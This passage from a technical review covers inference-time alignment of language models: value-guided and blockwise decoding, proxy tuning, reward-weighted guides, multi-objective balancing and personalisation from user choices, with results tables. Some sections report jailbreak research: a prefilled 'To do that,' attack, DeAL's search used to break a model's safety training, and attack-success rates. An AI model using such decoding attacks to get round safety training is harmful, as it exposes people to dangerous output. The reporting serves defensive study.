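Even a value function trained on fragments makes errors, and they can compound over many tokens, as in sequential Monte Carlo. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two tokens, *a* and *b*, that are equally probable and equally good. Suppose the value function overestimates W by 10% whenever the text ends in *a*. The system then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time (1.1/2.1). A 400-token text contains *a* 210 times on average instead of 200, which is well within normal variation. A 10,000-token text contains it 5,238 times instead of 5,000, a difference of almost five standard deviations, so the system almost never produces a text typical of the correct distribution.

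A delay in the value function's scores can be worse than a small error in them. If the function reflects a token's effect only after the next token is added, it gives every candidate the same score, and the system samples as if it had no guidance. The late information would still be useful if the system could go back, so Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which at each point either adds a token or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the value function and the reference model. They prove that this avoids the build-up of errors for a broad class of value functions. In their tests, which included balanced brackets and test cases for Python programs, VGB followed the target distribution more closely than simpler methods. They did not test it on human preferences.

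### Choosing among blocks of text

The blockwise version of Controlled Decoding generates K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there, instead of scoring every token. The value function compares only a few fragments, each with enough new text to tell them apart. The user can also see the first block as soon as the system chooses it, whereas best-of-n has to finish every response first.

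Choosing the best candidate block by block takes fewer candidates than choosing among whole responses because the effect of each choice adds up. By the usual formula, choosing the best of 6 shifts the output distribution from the original model's by a KL divergence of up to 0.96 nats. Over three blocks the limit is 2.88 nats, about the same as for choosing the best of 50 whole responses (2.93 nats).

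Mudgal and colleagues compared their methods with best-of-n, PPO and DPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They first used response length as the reward, to rule out errors from a reward model. At equal KL divergence, token-by-token guidance produced longer responses than PPO and DPO. Blockwise CD-Q did better still, matching best-of-n with 6 candidates instead of 50. The paper's claim of similar reward with up to ten times fewer candidates is based on this experiment.

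The results for human preferences were weaker. When the reward was a prediction of which replies people would find helpful and harmless, token-by-token guidance improved little on existing methods. Blockwise selection was far better than PPO, as judged by a larger language model, but didn't match best-of-n. It also fell short of best-of-n in summarisation. Best-of-n probably did better largely because it could score finished text with the original reward model, which was more accurate than the value functions. Larger blocks, up to the 32 tokens tested, gave better results for the same divergence.

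Comparisons at equal KL divergence are imperfect, as Gao and colleagues found, and the divergences for best-of-n and blockwise selection are only upper bounds.

The value function doesn't have to be tied to one language model, which is a practical advantage. Mudgal and colleagues used theirs to guide two larger versions of PaLM 2 without retraining, and the results matched those of best-of-n.

### Looking ahead before choosing

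A system can avoid scoring fragments by briefly finishing them. DeAL, the method of Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, extends each of the k most probable next tokens by up to l further tokens, using greedy search. It then chooses the token with the highest

log P(text with the token) + λ · h(text with the token and its extension)

where h is a reward model or a rule, such as a limit on length. The system discards the extensions and repeats the process for the next token. With k = 10 and l = 32, it writes up to 320 extra tokens for every token it keeps, so a response of 100 tokens takes about as much generation as best-of-320.

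People judged responses from MPT-7B-instruct, an open model. The table gives the share they judged harmless in answer to malicious questions, and helpful in answer to ordinary requests.

| Method | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43% | 33% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63% | 60% |
| Selecting finished candidates for harmlessness | 40% | 53% |
| DeAL with a harmlessness reward | 100% | 23% |
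| DeAL with a helpfulness reward | 20% | 77% |
| DeAL with a joint reward | 100% | 67% |

Choosing among finished candidates did little to make answers harmless, apparently because beam search seldom produced a harmless candidate. DeAL could turn away from a harmful answer within its first few words. But when it optimised only harmlessness or only helpfulness, the other suffered. On a smaller model, DeAL matched RLHF in harmlessness (83% and 80%) but not in helpfulness (53% and 70%). Using DeAL and RLHF together gave 93% for harmlessness and 70% for helpfulness.

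Guidance also resisted a simple attack that adds the start of a compliant answer, "To do that,", to a malicious question. Under this attack, DeAL kept 73% of responses harmless, compared with 20% for safety instructions. The researchers also used the same kind of search to break a fine-tuned model's safety training, and succeeded in all four examples they tried. Such an attack requires control over the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers usually withhold.

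### The cost of scoring every token

The slowdown from guidance depends mainly on the size of the scorer relative to the language model and on the number of candidates. The table includes both measured times and calculated amounts of computation. The *Length Value Model*, from a 2026 paper of that name, predicts how much text remains instead of what people would prefer, but it works in the same way at each step.

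| Method | Setting | Cost relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Dialogue model with 400 million parameters, classifier with 300 million | 8.7 times (measured) |
| RAD | GPT-2 Large, 20 candidates | 3.4 times (calculated) |
| RAD | LLaMA 65B, 20 candidates | 1.03 times (calculated) |
| PARGS | GPT-2 Large, 10 candidates | 5.3 times (calculated) |
| PARGS | Llama 2 7B, 10 candidates | 1.5 times (calculated) |
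| *Length Value Model* | Scoring at every step | 4.55 times (measured) |
| *Length Value Model* | Scoring only where the generator is uncertain | 1.90 times (measured) |

The calculated figures understate waiting time because they only count arithmetic operations. The scorer also has to wait for the language model to propose candidates, and the language model has to wait for the scores before it can continue. Deng and Raffel also point out that storing calculations for every candidate uses memory, which reduces the number of texts a processor can handle at once. In tests reported in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), ARGS took an average of 14 seconds per prompt.

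An early solution was to build the scorer into the language model. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a dialogue model a second output layer, which predicts for every token in the vocabulary whether adding it would make the text undesirable. The system multiplies the two outputs:

P(z) ∝ P_language(z) · P_acceptable(z)^γ

DIRECTOR scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass through the network. It took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the original model and 1.99 for FUDGE. On 150 toxic prompts, people judged 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe, compared with 54 of the original model's. The design gives up some of the flexibility of decoding methods, because Arora and colleagues trained the shared network for both language modeling and classification. When they kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the classifier, 78% of replies passed an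 automatic safety test, compared with 90% when they trained both. Autoregressive reward models, which the next section describes, also score all next tokens in one pass but stay separate from the language model.

### Guidance at a few uncertain positions

Where the reference model is almost certain of the next token, guidance seldom changes the choice. The *Length Value Model* therefore skips such positions, and it needed to score only 19.5% of the steps. Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), from Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also acts only where the language model is uncertain, and it uses the reward model to propose tokens as well as to judge them:

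1. Generate text until the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold.
2. Use the reward model's gradient to choose a token and insert it.
3. Let the language model continue to the next uncertain position.
4. Make several versions of this segment in the same way and keep the one with the highest reward.

The gradient estimates how the reward would change if a token's representation moved towards another token's. One backward pass through the reward model gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens the language model would almost never generate. GGRO can therefore reach responses that best-of-n is unlikely to sample.

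Lin and Zhang tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a reward model of the same size. The attack prompts already contained the start of a harmful answer. SEA, an earlier method, uses gradients to adjust the token scores directly.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
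| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 2.0% | 7.34 | 49.9% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

GGRO clearly helped most against the attacks, where the language model's own continuations were often harmful. It scored only slightly higher than best-of-64 on helpfulness, and it refused more harmless requests. In a separate run without the gradients, which amounts to choosing the best of several segments, attacks succeeded 38% of the time instead of 26%. With a 3-billion-parameter language model and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%, and it scored the same as best-of-64 on helpfulness.

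At the setting that Lin and Zhang recommend, inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text. For 100 replies of at most 150 tokens each, GGRO took 252 minutes, compared with 201 for best-of-64 and 212 for ARGS. On MMLU-Pro, where the answers are longer and GGRO used a higher threshold, it took 367 minutes, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64 and 1,455 for ARGS.

### Loss of fluency

Best-of-n returns text that the reference model wrote without interference, so its responses are usually as fluent as the model's other responses. Guidance changes the text as it is being written, and one strange token affects everything after it. In the couplet test, FUDGE's lines had an average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, of 71, compared with 44 for the original model. An automatic grammar score also fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Some loss of fluency was unavoidable because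 the couplet rules excluded most ordinary sentences.

Stronger guidance can make the text less relevant and less fluent. Khanov and colleagues found that a high reward weight w made ARGS's replies less relevant to the prompt, and eventually lowered even the reward it was meant to raise. They suspect that ARGS was choosing tokens that raised the reward immediately but made the whole response worse. Deng and Raffel found that strengthening RAD lowered toxicity but also made the text less fluent. Lin and Zhang report that SEA often produced incoherent text and was less helpful than the unguided model in their tests. GGRO avoids most of this incoherence by always inserting the token that the gradient favours most. When Lin and Zhang instead drew the token at random from the gradient-based probabilities, incoherent words appeared and accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 95% to 89%.

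Most token-by-token methods limit the damage by considering only the k most probable tokens, as top-k sampling does, with k typically between 10 and 200. This cut-off also excludes some good words, and it doesn't prevent a series of individually plausible tokens from adding up to a poor text. In English–German translation, Rashid and colleagues found that ARGS lowered the BLEU score of greedy search from 31.7 to 29.4, while a greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2. The margins of error were about 3.5 points, so neither change is certain.

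## Steering with a second language model, and balancing several goals

A value function needs its own training, but a language model already trained on human preferences can guide decoding in a similar way. Comparing its token probabilities with those from before that training shows which tokens the training made more likely, and a decoder can apply the same changes to another model's probabilities.

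### The reward inside a pair of models

In theory, RLHF turns the reference model into the tilted distribution:

π_tuned(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by π_ref(y|x), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π_tuned(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it can't change which response to that prompt has the higher reward. If training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another, their rewards differ by β · log 4, or about 1.4β. DPO uses the same rearrangement for training.

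Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that the formula applies to any tuned model, even one trained without a reward model. Every tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward β · log(π_tuned/π_ref). This reward describes what the training changed, which may differ from what people wanted changed.

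The log ratio is also a sum with one term per token. In the previous section's notation, with y for the text so far, z for a possible next token and W for the average of exp(r/β) over possible endings, a tuned model that matches the tilted distribution exactly has

π_tuned(z | x, y) / π_ref(z | x, y) = W(x,y,z) / W(x,y)

The two models together therefore provide the soft value of every possible next token, up to a constant.

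### Transferring a small model's training to a larger one

*DExperts* (2021) used such differences to steer a language model with an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text, such as toxic comments. The decoder gives each token the score

base model's score + α · (expert's score − anti-expert's score)

and turns the scores into probabilities. A token's score here is the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant shared by all tokens, and α sets the strength of the steering.

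In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) apply this formula to a large untuned model. The expert is a small tuned model, the anti-expert is the same model before tuning, and α is 1. Mitchell's team derives the same rule from the reward formula and calls its version emulated fine-tuning.

One of their examples asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which. The large untuned model knows the place but may give the year instead. With invented probabilities, the combination works like this:

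| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Beijing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for each city by 2.4 and divided its probability for the year by 15. Applying the same factors to the large model's probabilities makes the correct city clearly the most likely choice.

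The result only approximates tuning the large model, because the small pair's ratios reflect how the small model would finish the text, even though the large model will finish it. The models must share a vocabulary, and the decoder needs the large model's token probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 towards more recent knowledge using only the probabilities of the five most probable tokens.

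### How much the large model gains

Liu's team used a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. Higher is better in every row of the table.

| Test | 70B, untuned | 7B, tuned | 70B, steered | 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
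| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models across tests that included one for toxicity. But the small tuned model alone had closed much of that gap. Steering closed about 70% of the remaining gap between the tuned 7B and 70B models on open-ended instructions, 31% in mathematics and 27% on multiple-choice questions. The steered model did better than the tuned one on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, and the researchers suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

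Steering can also be worse than using the small model alone. When a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in Python steered a general 13-billion-parameter model, the combination solved 65.7% of one set of programming problems within ten attempts, compared with 68.9% for the small model alone.

Mitchell and colleagues separated the effects of model size in the two stages of training. Using a larger untuned model mainly made answers more accurate, while taking the tuning from a larger model mainly made them more helpful. Steering a large untuned model with a pair of small models gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that came from switching to the large tuned model. The researchers used GPT-4 for fact-checking, and its judgments of whether an answer contained an error matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time. However, the researchers judged GPT-4 correct in most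 of the 30 disagreements they checked.

Running three models is slow, but the small tuned model usually picks the same token as the combination. In Mitchell's faster version, the small tuned model writes eight tokens ahead, and the other two models check all eight at once. On one set of questions, this raised the speed from 6 to 15 tokens per second without changing the output. The large tuned model alone produced 9 tokens per second.

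### Changing the strength of tuning afterwards

The same ratio lets a developer adjust how strongly a tuned model follows its reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix the tuned and untuned versions of one model:

π(z | x, y) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y)^(1−s) · π_tuned(z | x, y)^s

At s = 0 this is the reference model, and at s = 1 it is the tuned model. Other values imitate a model trained with β/s instead of β. In the three-response example from the first section, a model tuned with β = 1 gives response C 42% of the time. Raising its probability ratios to the power 4 gives the distribution for β = 0.25, where C's probability is above 99%. The relation is exact for whole responses and approximate when a decoder applies it token by token.

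Liu and Guo's team asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. At s = 0 it gave instructions, and at s = 1/6 it condemned crime but still offered an overview. At s = 1 it advised against the idea, and at s = 10 it refused in garbled text with words run together. A developer can use such tests to find a promising β without training a new model for each value. Decoding with both models doubles the computation and memory, so the team suggests training a single model once the strength has been chosen.

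### A reward model that scores every next token

If no tuned model exists, a developer can train a guide directly on preference data. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a language model π_r as the reward model. The reward of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities:

r(x,y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with this sum as the reward, multiplied by a constant. Unlike the DPO loss, it doesn't involve the reference model's probabilities. The decoder then chooses the next token from

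π(z | x, y) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y) · π_r(z | x, y)^(1/β)

One pass through each model scores the whole vocabulary, whereas ARGS needs a separate score for each candidate token.

The design also avoids the arbitrary scores that an ordinary reward model can give to partial responses. Because π_r's probabilities sum to one at every step, its rewards for all finished responses determine its scores for every partial response. Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt. But the proof is about whole responses, and the decoder rescales probabilities at each token, so its output only approximates the tilted distribution.

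GPT-4 compared the methods' replies to 300 prompts. The methods used 7-billion-parameter models, and replies were limited to 128 tokens. Transfer-Q briefly looks ahead before choosing each token.

| Comparison | First method wins | Tie | Second method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against ARGS | 65% | 8% | 26% |
| GenARM against DPO | 48% | 7% | 45% |
| ARGS against DPO | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66% | 6% | 28% |

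GenARM clearly beat the other decoding methods in the table, but its small lead over DPO could be due to chance. A reply took 7.3 seconds with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS and 131 with Transfer-Q.

Xu and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter guide with larger models from the Tülu 2 family. It nearly matched DPO on the 13-billion-parameter model and recovered more than 70% of the improvement from DPO training on the 70-billion-parameter model. At every size, it did better than best-of-16 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS often produced gibberish in long replies. A small guide can therefore steer a model ten times its size, but *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the guide often needs dedicated training.

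### Model pairs that made results worse

A method called Nudging needs less compute because it uses an existing small chat model, and only when the large model is uncertain. If the large model's top token has a probability of at least 0.4, the method keeps that token. Otherwise it uses the small model's top token.

Gan, Li and Luo (June 2026) tested this in *To Intervene or Not* with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks. The guides had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the untuned models had 8 or 9 billion. The results depended heavily on which guide was paired with which model. A small Qwen guide made a larger Qwen model worse on every benchmark and had mixed effects on Llama and Gemma models. Llama and Gemma guides helped more often, both within and across families.

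Pairs in which the guide supplied more tokens tended to do worse, especially when its share exceeded about 20%. Gan and colleagues suggest that the guide also struggles where the large model is uncertain, and that a bad token then creates more uncertainty. Differences in vocabulary didn't explain the failures. Ignoring the guide after it had supplied 15% of the tokens reduced mathematics accuracy for all four pairs tested, because doing so also discarded good suggestions.

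Their alternative, BlendIn, averages the two models' distributions at uncertain positions. The guide's share is

p_guide / (p_guide + p_large) + 0.1 · q

where p_guide and p_large are the probabilities of each model's top token, and q is the large model's probability for the guide's top token. If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the guide gets 69% of the weight. This helps only if the guide is less confident when it is wrong.

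The advertised improvement of up to 50% was a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100. On the full test sets, BlendIn improved accuracy by at most two percentage points over Nudging, and the margins of error were larger than the gains. The 100-question samples were also unreliable. When Qwen guided Llama, Nudging's accuracy on a safety test was 3% in the sample and 52% on the full set. The guide's share of tokens may still be a useful early warning, since a developer can measure it on a few prompts.

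### Adding up several goals

A decoder can use a separate guide for each goal and add their scores with chosen weights:

π(z | x, y) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y) · exp( w₁ · s₁(z) + w₂ · s₂(z) )

Suppose a user asks how to post a message that looks as if it came from the president. One guide scores the first word of the reply for helpfulness, and the other scores it for harmlessness.

| First word | Reference probability | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Weights 1 and 0 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0 and 1 |
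|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Instead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Sorry | 0.1 | −2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

With equal weights, "Instead" becomes the top choice because it is acceptable for both goals. Changing the weights requires no training. Mitchell's team balanced two DPO models this way, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and Xu's team did the same with two GenARM guides. The GenARM guides gave a balance comparable to that of reinforcement learning, which requires a new training run for each set of weights.

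Each separate guide adds computation, and because the guides learn independently, their scores may conflict in ways that the weights don't control well. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a single guide that takes the weights as an input. A small matrix computed from the weights adjusts the guide's parameters. Each training step draws random weights, adjusts the guide to them and minimises the weighted sum of the goals' losses.

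*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) first computes features that all goals share, then scales and shifts them according to the weights. This is meant to keep features for different goals from interfering with one another. The table compares 7-billion-parameter guides for helpfulness and harmlessness. "Range" is the hypervolume, which measures how good and varied the achievable combinations of the two goals are. "Weighted reward" is the sum of the goals' rewards, each multiplied by its requested weight.

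| Method | Range, steering a 7B model | Weighted reward, 7B | Range, steering a 65B model | Weighted reward, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 97.7 | 1.78 | 111.7 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 2.75 | 120.9 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.2 | 3.58 | 131.8 | 3.76 |

In a test with three goals, PARM and UniARM both took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 18.6 for GenARM. The weighted reward, which Xie and colleagues describe as a measure of how well responses match the requested weights, also rises if a method simply gets higher rewards overall. Reward models supplied both the training labels and the scores, so the results don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

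### Choosing the weights

When goals conflict, no setting is best for all of them. Lin and colleagues asked PARM for help with insurance fraud. It listed ways to cheat an insurer when all the weight was on helpfulness, and it refused and suggested legal ways to save money when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, it offered steps to "reduce the risk of getting caught" and then advised making accurate claims. This answer is confused, since accurate claims aren't fraud, although Lin and colleagues present such answers as balanced. A weighted sum can produce a muddled compromise like this when the sensible choice is to put one goal first.

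The example also shows why it matters who controls the weights. Users who can set them freely can turn off the preference for harmless answers, but if the developer fixes them, everyone gets the same balance. Often nobody knows the right weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights tuned on one set of prompts may not suit another, and that demographic information is a poor guide to what an individual wants. Systems can also learn the balance from a person's earlier choices, as the next section describes.

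### Protecting the goal that does worst

Son and colleagues avoid choosing weights by looking for the response that does best under the least favourable ones. Their method, robust multi-objective decoding, solves

max over π, min over w: λ · Σ_g w_g · V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where V_g is the expected value for goal g, the weights w_g add up to one, and λ sets the strength of guidance. The system uses blockwise selection with one value function per goal. For each set of candidate blocks, it adjusts the weights step by step towards the worst case and keeps the block with the highest weighted value.

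Suppose that there are three candidate blocks:

| Block | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Equal weights favour A despite its low harmlessness. If we ignore the KL penalty, 0.3 and 0.7 are worst-case weights because they reduce the best available value to 0.40. No weights can reduce it further, because B is worth 0.40 under all of them, and the method therefore picks B.

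In the main test, the system chose among 16 blocks of 16 tokens each, and GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method beat the reference model 59.1% of the time on the lower of the two ratings, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. With about 1,000 prompts, this difference could be due to chance. The advantage was larger when reward models scored the responses. Finding the weights added less than 5% to the running time of ordinary blockwise selection. The lowest reward fell as the number of goals grew to ten, but it stayed higher than with equal weights.

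The worst case also depends on how the rewards are scaled. Reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero point, so adding a constant to one model's scores can change which goal scores lowest. So a developer who sets the scales is still choosing a balance between the goals, even without setting weights.

### Setting a limit on harm

It may be easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how much weight harmlessness should have. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, maximise a helpfulness reward r while keeping the average of a predicted harm score c below a limit. Their method, LARA, replaces the reward with

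r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y)

and finds the λ that just meets the limit. It samples responses to a small set of prompts, reweights them by exp((r − λ·c)/β) and calculates the average harm score. Since a larger λ never raises this average, a simple search finds the right value.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses. One has a reward of 2 and a harm score of 1, and the other has a reward of 1 and a harm score of −1. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the reweighted system gives the more harmful response 73% of the time, for an average harm score of 0.46. At λ = 0.5, the two responses are equally likely and the average is 0. If the limit on the average is 0, LARA sets λ to 0.5. A larger λ would also meet the limit, but would reduce helpfulness unnecessarily.

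The calculation assumes that the system samples whole responses from the tilted distribution. Best-of-n approximates this, but Chittepu and colleagues describe the chosen λ as a heuristic when guidance is applied token by token. The limit also applies only to average harm, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

In tests on language models with 3 billion parameters, best-of-n with LARA gave more helpful answers than SafeDPO, a version of DPO that takes safety into account, and was about as harmless, according to separate reward and harm models. Safe RLHF, which applies the same kind of limit during training, gave the best balance overall. Token-by-token guidance gave more harmless but less helpful answers than the reference model.

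Changing λ made little difference to GPT-4o mini's ratings of the best-of-n responses. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and harm models' scores. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT's ratings of both qualities reflect a general impression of the response. Alternatively, the reward and harm models may share biases with the models that selected the responses, so their scores reflect differences that don't affect an independent judge's ratings. Human ratings could help decide between these explanations.

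## Feedback from the person using the system

The feedback models in earlier sections mostly learn from judgements collected in advance from many people. The person using a system can supply information that those judgements don't contain, such as what the text is for and how they like it written. They can do this by choosing between responses, correcting the text or commenting on it. The system can also store this feedback for later requests.

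### Learning a user's taste from choices

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, describe a method that starts without any information about the user. The reference model's weights stay fixed while a small reward model learns from the user's choices. Each round has five steps:

1. The user makes a request, and the system writes two responses token by token.
2. For the first response, it picks the token z with the highest P(z) + ω · r(text with z), where P is the reference model's probability, r is the small reward model's score and ω sets the strength of guidance.
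3. For the second response, it adds a bonus for tokens that would make the user's choice more informative.
4. The user picks the response they prefer.
5. The system retrains the reward model on all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and guides the next round with it.

The rule in the second step is almost the same as the one in ARGS, except that the reward model represents one person.

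The bonus comes from research on dueling bandits, which are problems where a system repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. A system that always picked the two most promising options might never discover that the user would prefer something else. T-POP therefore looks for differences that earlier choices have not tested. For each weight i in the reward model, it calculates how sensitive each response's score is to that weight. If dᵢ is the difference between the two responses' sensitivities, the bonus is proportional to

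√( Σᵢ dᵢ² / Vᵢ )

where Vᵢ starts at 1 and grows as the system shows the user pairs that differ in that respect. Suppose that one weight reflects length and another reflects warmth, and that earlier pairs have raised V to 25 for length but left it at 1 for warmth. A difference of 1 in length then earns a bonus of 0.2, while the same difference in warmth earns 1. The second response will therefore tend to differ in warmth.

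Qu and colleagues tested the method using GPT-4o in place of real users. GPT-4o simulated a user who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, and a separate reward model scored the results. Scores rose steeply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked after 40 to 60. The table shows one test, in which the simulated user wanted concise answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Amulet is an earlier method that also adjusts token choices during decoding.

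| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.39 |
| Stating the preference in the prompt | 0.44 |
| Amulet | 0.67 |
| T-POP after 5 comparisons | 0.56 |
| T-POP after 10 comparisons | 0.63 |
| T-POP after full training | 0.66 |

T-POP scored 14.7% higher than Amulet on average across three language models, but the two scored about the same on Llama. T-POP took 23 seconds per request, compared with 11 for Amulet.

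A test with reversed choices raises doubts about the source of the gain. When the researchers reversed 30% of the simulated user's choices, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they interpret as robustness to noise. But with about half the choices reversed, the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward model. Choices that are right half the time contain no information about what the user wants, so unless this run was lucky, part of the improvement must have come from something other than the user's preferences.

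The method also requires a lot of effort from the user. Twenty comparisons between responses of up to 128 tokens can mean reading about 5,000 tokens, whereas someone who wants concise answers can say so in a few words. In the same test, GPT-4o chose answers written with such an instruction over unpersonalised ones more than 96% of the time, almost as often as it chose T-POP's. T-POP had a larger advantage with two other judges. Comparisons are probably most useful for tastes that people recognise but can't easily describe.

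### Tastes that change with the topic

One person in a dataset of human preferences chose a numbered recipe for lasagne but flowing prose about last-minute studying. A single reward model for that person might learn a compromise that suits neither topic. *EXACT* instead learns which named attributes, such as "concise", "empathetic" or "analytic", the person wanted for each past request.

The method has a list of 42 attributes. For each past choice, it looks for the set A of three attributes that maximises

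log π_ref(y₊ | x, A) − log π_ref(y₋ | x, A)

where y₊ is the response the person chose, y₋ is the one they rejected, and the attributes appear in a line after the prompt x. Suppose that without attributes the two log-probabilities are −120 and −118, a difference of −2. If adding "concise" changes them to −112 and −121, the difference becomes 9, so a wish for brevity would help explain the choice. The search adds the best attribute one at a time, which takes 123 evaluations instead of the 11,480 needed to try every set of three.

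When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past request and adds that request's three attributes to the prompt. The reference model then generates the response as usual. Finding and adding the attributes takes about 5% of the total response time.

*EXACT* used choices by real annotators, with about 20 per person in one dataset and 20 to 100 in the other. After learning from 80% of a person's choices, the method predicted the rest with 60% to 67% accuracy, depending on the language model and the dataset. Putting the person's whole history in the prompt gave 54% to 64%. Each test covered ten people, and the researchers repeated it with two more random selections. The evidence about the quality of new responses is weaker, because no annotator read them. Gemini 3 Flash, which saw each person's past choices, chose the personalised response over the base model's response 72%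 to 78% of the time.

Moderate accuracy is unsurprising because a single choice gives little evidence of why the person made it. Two responses can differ in length, tone and content at once, so several sets of attributes may explain the choice equally well.

Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, also let preferences vary between requests. Their method, ID-TAP, uses the user's history to prepare 400 personas, which are written descriptions of how the assistant should behave, and then chooses among them. For example, a "creative collaborator" might suit brainstorming and a "rigorous critic" editing. ID-TAP changes only the prompt, so it works with models whose token probabilities are hidden.

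For each request, the user makes ten comparisons between a response from the persona that currently looks best and a response from a challenger. The system picks the challenger with the lowest

(predicted gap in quality)² / (expected reduction in uncertainty)

Suppose that challenger A is 0.1 behind the leader and comparing the two would reduce uncertainty by 0.01, while challenger B is 0.3 behind and comparing it with the leader would reduce uncertainty by 0.2. The ratios of squared gap to uncertainty reduction are 1.0 and 0.45, so the system picks B, which looks slightly worse than A but would make the user's answer much more informative.

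ID-TAP's users were all simulated. When a language model made the choices, ID-TAP's final responses beat unpersonalised ones 83.6% of the time on average across seven datasets, compared with 79.3% for the best competing method. In a second set of tests, a formula made the choices by comparing each response's wording with a hidden target text. On five of the datasets, ID-TAP overtook the competing methods after about four comparisons. When two responses had overlap scores of 0.25 and 0.20, the formula had only a 51% chance of choosing the better one, so these choices were nearly random. A real user might be more consistent.

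Picking the challenger at random worked nearly as well, lowering the score by 0.005 to 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the three datasets where Mao and colleagues tried it. A user making ten comparisons would also have to read twenty responses before the final one, which few people would do for an ordinary email. Mao and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

### Correcting the text while the system writes

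Users can show the system exactly which words they want by correcting its output. In interactive translation, the system suggests how the sentence might continue, and the translator accepts the next word or types a different one. After a correction, the system regenerates the rest of the sentence.

Language models are well suited to this because they already choose each token based on the text so far. In *Neural Interactive Translation Prediction*, Knowles and Koehn (2016) replaced the system's earlier words with the translator's. The table shows part of a German sentence about a company that is hiring.

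| Translator's word | System's suggestion | Probability of the suggestion | Probability of the translator's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| staff | staff | 23% | 23% |
| levels | numbers | 69% | 3% |
| rising | increasing | 40% | 35% |
| from | from | 97% | 97% |

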